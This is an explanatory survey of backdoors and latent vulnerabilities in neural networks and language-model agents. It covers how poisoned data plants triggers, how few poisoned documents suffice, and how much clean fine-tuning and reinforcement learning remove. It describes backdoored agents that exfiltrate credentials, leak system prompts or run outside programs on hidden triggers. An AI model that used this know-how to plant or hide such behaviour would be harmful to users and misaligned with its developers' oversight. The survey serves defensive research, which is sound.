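# Latent vulnerabilities in neural networks that survive fine-tuning and activate on rare inputs

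## What a latent vulnerability is and how it is measured

A latent vulnerability is a defect in a trained neural network that has no visible effect on ordinary inputs, causes a failure on rare ones, and survives fine-tuning before deployment. Defects that attackers plant are called backdoors or trojans, while others arise unintentionally during ordinary training. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a sample of typical inputs, which doesn't reveal a latent vulnerability because typical inputs don't trigger it.

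Khilar (2026) gives an introductory example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A small language model learns to name capital cities and to disregard wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model still answers Lima. Someone then secretly adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and in which the answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The resulting model still answers Lima unless the question begins with that phrase, in which case it answers Quito. The phrase is the trigger, the input condition that activates the defect, and agreeing with the user's mistake is the target behaviour. Testing alone would be unlikely to find the phrase, because the model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) and a trigger can combine several of them.

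### Weights, training and borrowed models

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The file of trained weights does not record which weights serve which purpose.

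Developers train a language model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example outputs, such as records of bug fixes. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and each attempt is scored with a reward. For example, a coding model might earn full reward for a patch that resolves the reported issue. "Fine-tuning" means any further training of an existing model, including SFT and RL.

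Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. Developers can store and share the adapter as a small separate file.

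Many developers start from a model that someone else trained because it is cheaper than training their own. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) contrasted the weeks of computation on many processors needed to train an image network with the few hours on one processor needed to adapt it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, and described a new layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's base models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) drew up family trees for 1.86 million models on the same platform and found that one IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Cursor, which makes programming tools, also built its commercial coding model, Composer 2, on the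 open model Kimi K2.5 (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*).

### Three properties that can come apart

A latent vulnerability stays dormant on ordinary inputs, activates on rare ones, and persists through later training. Each property can occur without the others, and assuming all three after finding one causes a good deal of confusion.

Many backdoors lie dormant until a rare input activates them, but are easily weakened or removed by fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple backdoors nearly disappeared after clean fine-tuning, which is further training on data containing neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. The trigger stopped working altogether on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and worked less than 5% of the time on LLaMA3.2-1B. These still count as backdoors, though weak ones, because persistence is a matter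 of degree.

A defect can also have a specific trigger without being properly dormant. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a trigger, in this case a hint pointing to a wrong option. But the same training lowered accuracy on questions without a hint from 57.5% to 45.5%, and a developer who compared the model with its original would have noticed. Their other model, fine-tuned on insecure computer code, had no specific trigger. It gave harmful answers to everyday remarks, such as suggesting expired medications to a user who was bored. On a set of eight open-ended prompts, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned, so a short conversation would expose the defect.

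Persistence without dormancy is common. For example, a model may misspell a familiar name in every answer and keep doing so after SFT on other subjects, a defect that anyone can see. A network can also have dormancy alone, when it contains the components of a failure that no input triggers until further training revives the behaviour.

A vulnerability can have these properties without anyone having planted it. When He and colleagues gave their hinted questions to the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B, it switched to the wrong option on 26.1% of those it could answer correctly without a hint, though nobody had planted that habit. Deliberate training raised the figure to 70.3%, so it partly strengthened a habit the model already had. In 2017, Gu and colleagues similarly distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network nobody has tampered with misclassify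 it. They described the latter as "bugs in non-malicious models". Most of the experimental evidence still comes from planted defects, because a researcher who chose the trigger can check whether it still works. These results can be applied to unplanted defects only with some caution.

### Attack success rate and false triggering rate

Two numbers describe how a backdoor behaves. Write $\pi$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ for the same input with the trigger $\delta$ inserted, and $a^*$ for the target behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define the attack success rate (ASR) and the false triggering rate (FTR) as

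$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the model produces the target behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ takes the average over inputs. ASR is therefore the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and FTR is the same share for untriggered inputs.

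Zhan and colleagues applied this to coding agents, language models that read a software repository and issue commands. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a file of credentials to an outsider. They prepared 100 triggered inputs from distinct tasks and 100 clean counterparts, and let the model continue each triggered input once. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the command appeared in all 100 triggered cases before the developer's training, an ASR of 100%. After 3,000 updates of SFT on harmless data it appeared in 20, and the ASR was still 20% after a further stage of RL. The command appeared on none of the 100 clean inputs at any point they checked during RL, so the FTR was 0%.

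The FTR is needed to interpret the ASR, because a model that issued the command on every input would score 100% on both and would be visibly broken rather than backdoored. Samples of 100 also give imprecise estimates. An ASR of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%, and an FTR of 0% is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. The ASR also depends on how the tester inserts the trigger. When Zhan and colleagues put the same comment at the first possible place in the interaction instead of a random one, the ASR after SFT was 2% instead of 20%. An ASR therefore describes a model together with a test procedure, and a low one may mean only that the tester put the trigger in an unfavourable place.

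Researchers usually also measure how well the model performs its normal tasks, because an owner would reject a model that did them badly. Khilar uses clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. It stayed at about 88% for working backdoors. He et al. report an "exploit rate" that counts only questions the model gets right without the hint, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful triggering. This rate is similar to an attack success rate (ASR), but the two are not directly comparable.

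### BadNets and the first experiments

Gu and colleagues did much to shape the subject with their 2017 experiments on small image classifiers. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. The trainer must reach that level and still make the network fail on inputs the trainer chooses.

The first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner of the image that is otherwise always dark. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points over a network without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder variant, where the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next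 one up, the network gave the false label on more than 99% of triggered images. Its average error on clean images was slightly lower than that of the network without the backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%), so a customer checking accuracy on clean images would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. When the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, the network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the trigger. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

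In the last experiment, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a user retrains the network for a new task. They trained the backdoored American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network recognised 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from an American one without the backdoor. With the sticker present, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which they had deliberately strengthened the backdoor. Neurons that had responded only to the sticker in the American network also responded to it in the Swedish one.

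The backdoor persisted, but only as a loss of accuracy, not as a chosen false label. The user also retrained only the last few layers, as was common practice, and left the earlier layers containing those neurons unchanged. The experiment therefore showed that a backdoor can survive retraining that doesn't change the layers it depends on. It could not show what happens when later training changes all the weights.

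### Suppression and removal

The ASR can fall either because the basis of the behaviour has been removed from the weights or because the behaviour has been suppressed while its basis remains there. Both produce the same low ASR, so a single measurement is not enough to distinguish removal from suppression.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether cleaning removes a backdoor or only suppresses it. They took image classifiers that various cleaning methods had brought down to a low attack success rate (ASR) and retrained each for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. If a cleaned network relearned the backdoor much faster than a network that never had one, some of the backdoor must have remained. For two of the best cleaning methods, the ASR climbed back to roughly 82%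 and 85% on average. It stayed low in networks that had never contained the backdoor, which is evidence that the retraining was not simply teaching a new one. It also stayed low in networks that had been cleaned by training on the real trigger with correct labels, which suggests that a defender who knows the trigger can come close to removing the backdoor. Using a different measure, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also found that the original backdoors still existed in models after the defences they examined.

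Retraining on the trigger is a harsh test, though, and a developer with honest data would never do it by accident. He et al. tested a milder case, training on unrelated data, and found that it brought back only a little of the suppressed behaviour. SFT on correct answers cut the cheating rate of their GPT-OSS-20B model from 70.3% to 5.9%, and further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%, still well below the untampered model's 26.1%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 3.9% to 4.5%, which was within the variation between runs.

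### Where a defect can enter

An attacker can plant a vulnerability most easily through the training data, which requires no access to the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this the most common assumption about attackers in current research. In the 2017 digit experiments, the attack succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, and later attacks have needed far fewer. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on uploaded data, so an attacker can change the weights without seeing them.

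Whoever runs the training has more freedom. A hired trainer can alter the data, change settings such as the size of the training steps, or set weights directly, and the customer sees only the trained model.

An attacker who gains access to a stored weights file can replace or edit it after honest training has finished. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made networks, and found 22 entries without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a download. For one well-liked model, the published checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack. An attacker can also publish a poisoned LoRA adapter for others to download and merge into a sound model.

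The last way a defect can enter is through a third-party base model that already contains it. The developer's own data and training may be free of tampering, as in the coding-agent experiments of Zhan and colleagues, where the attacker had no access to either. The developer usually can't inspect the base model's earlier data and training. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

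Ordinary data and training can produce unplanted defects without any attacker. Models derived from a base model then inherit its defects in the same way they would inherit a backdoor.

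## How a rare input comes to control behaviour

A network learns a backdoor through the same training as everything else. When a small share of the training examples pair a trigger with the target behaviour, the model can fit all the examples only by learning to behave normally unless the trigger is present.

### Why training produces a conditional rule

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, write the training objective as a single sum over clean and poisoned examples:

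$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}}} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $y$ for the example's target output, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. Both kinds of example enter the sum in the same way, so a developer can minimise it without knowing that some examples are poisoned.

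In the capital-city example, suppose that one training example in a hundred begins with "Quartz ledger:" and asks the model to repeat the user's mistake, while the other 99 ask for the right answer. A model that ignores the phrase has to give the same probabilities in both cases. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired answer, so the best this model can do is to give the mistake a probability of 1%. Its average loss is then

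$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056.$$

A model that takes the phrase into account can bring the loss close to zero. Most of the average loss of 0.056 comes from the poisoned examples, which each have a loss of about 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a clean example. Although they are rare, the poisoned examples strongly affect the weight updates until the model can distinguish them from clean ones, and have very little effect after that.

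The clean examples keep the backdoor dormant. If the target behaviour spread to ordinary questions, the loss would rise on 99 in every 100 examples, and training would suppress the behaviour there. An attacker therefore gets a low FTR with almost no extra effort. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured this rate in models that operate a computer's command line, where the target behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an outsider's program. The command appeared in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of clean requests, and in at most 0.06% on the test tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without the poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present.

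The model learns the rule only as precisely as the clean examples require, though. Wen and colleagues also tried a trigger with two conditions, a rare token and a long input. The token was a much stronger signal than the length, so at first the model responded to it even in short inputs, although the training data included harmless examples of that kind. The false activations stopped only when the training data included more harmless examples near the length limit.

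*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for the rule inside the network, using models of 1 and 8 billion parameters (trainable weights) that continue an English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into many separate components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the language. Switching off other features, which carry information from layer to layer, suppressed the French or German, and activating some of them produced it without any trigger. Detecting the trigger and producing the behaviour are therefore partly separate processes.

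That may help explain why backdoors are easy to plant, since a model that can already write French needs only a new connection to that ability. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports something similar for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, the model's internal representation of a harmful request moved close to those of harmless ones, so the trigger seems to bypass the refusal without the model needing a new skill.

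### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers long described poisoning as a percentage of the training data. On that view, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and some of the smaller models were also trained on half or double that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set and ran each configuration three times.

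The attack was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, by measuring perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed.

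The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

It is not settled why the extra clean text makes so little difference. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data. In another experiment, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, but packing many of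 them into the same update made each one less effective. This is consistent with a need for successive updates but does not prove it.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the ASR. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, behaved the same way. Wen and colleagues used a different trigger and reached an average ASR of 91% with 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

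The figure of 250 is somewhere above the true minimum for one simple behaviour, and it can't be assumed to apply generally. Souly and colleagues tried only three counts of poisoned documents. They tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters and no complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, and they measured the gibberish backdoor before any chat training.

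Hu and colleagues have since tested an agent, and their results suggest that complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, including 2,500 poisoned documents. The model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues took both measurements after agent training was complete, so the 1.4% may be low partly because that training removed some of the behaviour.

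### A secret that never appears in the training text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can be made to learn secret replies to secret prompts even when neither the prompt nor the reply occurs in the training text. Searching the training data for odd phrases that recur with odd answers can therefore miss a backdoor. The researchers had a benign aim, which was to let the owner of a dataset use such a secret to find out whether someone had trained a model on it.

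The method works because different texts can change a model's weights in similar ways. The poisoned texts do not contain the secret, but training on them moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret would. The model learns the link between prompt and reply as a side effect.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data in which poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The secret prompt was a string of 256 random tokens. The researchers counted how often the correct token of the reply was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. For an unpoisoned model with a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this happens about 0.04% of the time. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the probability of the observed result without poisoning was below $10^{-55}$.

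That number leaves practically no doubt that the secret left a trace in the model, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. A reply among the 20 most likely predictions may still not be the one the model gives. Putting the secret directly into the training data also worked better than the indirect method. The poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and an automatic quality filter rated all of them as low quality. A search for the trigger in the data can miss a backdoor, but discarding incoherent text would have stopped this one. Bouaziz and colleagues did not examine whether the secret survives later training.

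### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, inserted sentences and altered characters among the early text triggers, and writing style, sentence structure and logical conditions among the later ones. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that spreads the parts of a trigger across the instruction and the text it refers to. The attack activates only when all the parts are present, so a tester who comes across just one would see normal behaviour.

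Other triggers depend on meaning rather than particular words. An attacker might make a model write negatively whenever the subject is a certain politician. The condition can also be narrower than a subject. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the test model reacts to people who talk obsessively about Harry Potter. A plain question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire* would not trigger it. Testing a model on a long list of topics could miss such a backdoor even if the list included the right topic.

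The trigger may also lie in the circumstances of a conversation. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents that misbehave when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) places the user in Reykjavik or gives a network address in a certain range. Other agents in the paper react to a request in French or Arabic, or to a formal tone. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) deals with backdoors that the speaker activates. People can set off these backdoors without typing anything unusual, and an attacker doesn't need access to the conversation.

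Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company. With the higher amount of poisoned data, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, but on only 10.5% of those with the rare string. After supervised fine-tuning, paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had (92.0% against 92.2%), so the model had learned the general pattern and not just a list of paths.

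A trigger can also depend on dates. Souly and colleagues mention 2024 experiments, by Hubinger and colleagues and by Price and colleagues, in which the trigger is a discussion of events that happened after the model's deployment. Such a backdoor is hard to test for before release because nobody can yet write a realistic prompt about those events. After release, users can set it off simply by discussing recent news.

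### Input length as a trigger

All of these triggers leave something in the text or its context that a filter could in principle detect. Wen and colleagues removed that possibility by using the input's length as the trigger. A language model compares the tokens of a text with one another, but this comparison ignores their order. Developers therefore add information about each token's position so that the model can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This also gives the model information about the input's length.

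In the basic experiment, four open models from different developers sorted news articles by topic, and the backdoor made them choose a fixed topic when the input reached a certain length. Other versions reacted to a range of lengths or to one exact length. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and version. The baseline is 25%, because a clean model chose the same topic on that share of triggered inputs, as some articles do belong to it. Accuracy on other inputs fell by less than one percentage point on Gemma-3-4B. On a harder test of general knowledge it fell by about 5.6 points, which a developer with a clean model for comparison might notice.

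Length usually correlates with things like subject or style, so Wen and colleagues checked what the model was reacting to. They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the limit of 90, and changed only the model's position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position made no difference, and the model still chose the target topic 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. The words hadn't changed, so the model must have been responding to the spacing between positions. A simple classifier could also read the length from the backdoored model's last layer without error. In a clean model, the length signal had partly faded by the last layer, since sorting news doesn't require it.

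Wen and colleagues then planted more harmful behaviours. One model revealed its system prompt when a request was long enough, even if that prompt was not in its training data. Another tried to email the conversation to an outsider as the user kept talking. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations with fewer than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 or more, although there were only 32 of these longer conversations.

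Even at its most aggressive setting, a filter that deletes unlikely words lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. The rate fell only because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who suspects the backdoor can still detect it by writing requests with the same meaning at different lengths and watching for a sudden change in behaviour.

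Unlike a secret phrase, a length trigger occurs by accident in ordinary data, which is a disadvantage for an attacker. Long, correctly labelled articles teach the model to ignore length. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to the training data, the attack success rate dropped to 78% for the version triggered by one exact length, but still reached 95% for the version triggered by any input above a length limit.

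They also tested whether unrelated retraining removes the backdoor. They planted the system-prompt leak with a dataset of programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model to sort news. The leak still occurred on about 40% of triggered inputs, down from nearly all of them before retraining. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so a developer checking accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment covers only one backdoor and one new task, but a 40% rate is far too high for anyone who relies on fine-tuning to remove backdoors from a borrowed model.

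### How exact a trigger is

An attacker chooses one trigger, but the model usually learns a somewhat broader one. The poisoned examples contain the exact phrase and the clean examples contain ordinary text, with typically no examples in between to show where the condition should end. Networks also represent similar inputs with similar numbers, so a near variant of the trigger can set off the same response. The length backdoor, for example, had a threshold of 64 tokens for leaking the system prompt, but it already leaked on 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67.

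Microsoft's researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger phrase can also activate a backdoor, and they count this among the signs that a model has one (The Hacker News, 2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the scanner that came out of this research.

Altered or partial triggers vary widely in how often they activate a backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" also responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often, while swapping the two words or leaving one out sharply reduced the attack success rate. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the full trigger "tell me seriously" worked on 99.2% of inputs and "seriously" alone on 20.9%. Triggers tended to work better when more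 of their words were kept.

The choice of trigger also affects which other inputs activate a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers. The first was a citation of an RFC, a type of numbered internet standard, and its backdoor also responded to other official-looking citations. The second trigger's backdoor responded only to that trigger and close variants of it. Test prompts full of citations and claims of authority would have caught the first backdoor and almost certainly missed the second.

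*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but position mattered a great deal in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. Those agents had already gone through further training and worked through long interactions, so a weakened backdoor may be more sensitive to position than a fresh one.

This imprecision makes an unknown trigger easier to find. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. If each of the trigger's two tokens had 20 substitutes that also worked, more than 400 of those phrases would set off the backdoor instead of one. When a half-right guess works a fifth of the time, the searcher can also use that result to choose the next guess, as scanners do.

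Souly and colleagues poisoned a model to switch to German when it saw a trigger, then tested it with similar phrases. Right after the poisoning, some of these phrases also made the model switch. Further training on clean text soon removed these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. An attacker who poisons the data early in training may therefore end up with a backdoor that is harder to find, because fewer similar phrases activate it.

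## What later training removes and what it leaves

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor, but how much remains varies widely between experiments. Some backdoors disappear within a few dozen updates, while others still work on almost every triggered input after thousands of clean examples. Much depends on how the backdoor got into the model and on settings such as the learning rate, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

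### Backdoors from pre-training

A backdoor from pre-training has to survive every later training stage before it reaches users. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first with SFT and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

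They tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas, or a preference for one brand of printer, so it affected anyone who asked about those subjects.

The gibberish attack survived best. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their answers were as predictable as those of clean models. The false beliefs and preferences also persisted, as did the attack that reveals the prompt. In the larger models, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written request did from a clean model, but in the smallest model it extracted less.

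The attack on harmful requests failed, since the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never learned the behaviour, so safety training did not remove it. Even before supervised fine-tuning, the models could not answer a harmful request coherently, and with the trigger present they often produced repetitive nonsense. A low attack success rate after training is evidence of removal only if the rate was high beforehand.

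This also limits the three positive results. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with a model trained without the poison. They couldn't measure most of the attacks before SFT because a newly pre-trained model does not yet work as a chatbot. Their experiment shows that a good deal survives, but not how much the later stages removed.

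Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or about one million tokens. These amounts are realistic for an attacker, because by their calculation someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could poison up to 0.27% of the dataset they sampled from. They trained on only about 5% of that dataset, so their results do not show how well the attacks would work in a fully trained model.

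Hu and colleagues, who poisoned the pre-training of command-line agents, measured the attack success rate after every stage. It was low after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and it rose once SFT taught the model that format. With the word "anthropic" in a file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Clean training can therefore make an inherited backdoor more active, and a developer who tested only the base model would have seen little of it.

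Further training may have weakened the behavior more than these figures show, though, because a prompt counts as a success if the model issues the command in just one of 32 attempts. If training cut the model's rate of issuing the command from half its attempts at a prompt to one in ten, the chance of that prompt counting as a success would fall only from near certainty to 97%.

### Supervised fine-tuning of a backdoored agent

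Researchers can measure how much of a backdoor later training removes by starting with a model whose backdoor is known to work. Zhan and colleagues did this with coding agents of three sizes, all with a 100% attack success rate when the developer received them. The developer then applied 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of solved programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The attacker, the developer and the testers used records from separate tasks, so the developer's data did not accidentally resemble the data that planted the backdoor.

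The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a plain backdoor and for one the attacker had prepared to survive later training. The trigger appeared either at a random point in the agent's interaction or at the first possible point, when the agent had done little or no work.

| Model | Backdoor | Random position, after SFT | Random position, after RL | First position, after SFT | First position, after RL |
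|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | plain | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | prepared | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | plain | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 7B | prepared | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | plain | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 30B | prepared | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

SFT caused most of the drop in the plain backdoors' ASR, but a 7% chance of sending credentials to an outsider is still a serious fault in an agent that handles thousands of files. The ASR fluctuated during SFT, so the result depends partly on when the developer stops training.

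Another 3,100 updates of SFT on the original records lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. Zhan and colleagues also trained a saved model with an ASR of 17% on 4,871 new records, and its ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. New data may therefore remove more of the vulnerability than repeated training on the same data. But the new records came from failed attempts at the tasks, and the researchers did not establish that the resulting model still worked well.

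An earlier version of the experiment, whose data partitions were not fully separate, gave much higher figures. After SFT, the plain backdoor had an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the stricter version. Copied records are unlikely to explain the difference, because the data that planted the backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's SFT data and one with the test data. The attacker's dataset was also slightly larger, and similar tasks could recur in different partitions, but Zhan and colleagues did not separate the effects of these factors. The 3B model's ASR differed about sixfold between the two versions, which is more than the difference between model sizes in either version.

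Backdoors survived far better in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025), which tested customer-service and web-browsing agents with a backdoor that made them send the user's data to an outside address. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for the customer-service agent and at 100% for the browsing agent. The browsing agent's clean data was the dataset originally used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed. This should have made the backdoor easier to remove, because the examples showed correct behaviour in familiar situations.

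The contrast with the coding agents is hard to explain. Boisvert and colleagues started from models trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned. But half of the examples that Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoor also contained the trigger, so a larger share of poison can't be the whole explanation. The tasks, triggers and clean training also differed. In the coding agents, the trigger could appear on any line of code in a long interaction, which may have made its connection to the backdoor behavior harder to learn firmly. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

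### Reinforcement learning

RL removes very little in the available experiments. They all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

In the random-position test of Zhan and colleagues, RL changed the ASR by no more than two percentage points for any of the six models, well within the uncertainty of 100 test inputs. Boisvert and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a customer-service agent trained on data that was 5% poison. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised the agent's task completion rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports similarly small changes in coding agents. The ASR of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 RL steps, and the ASR of a 9-billion-parameter model fell from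 84.1% to 83.8% over 22 steps.

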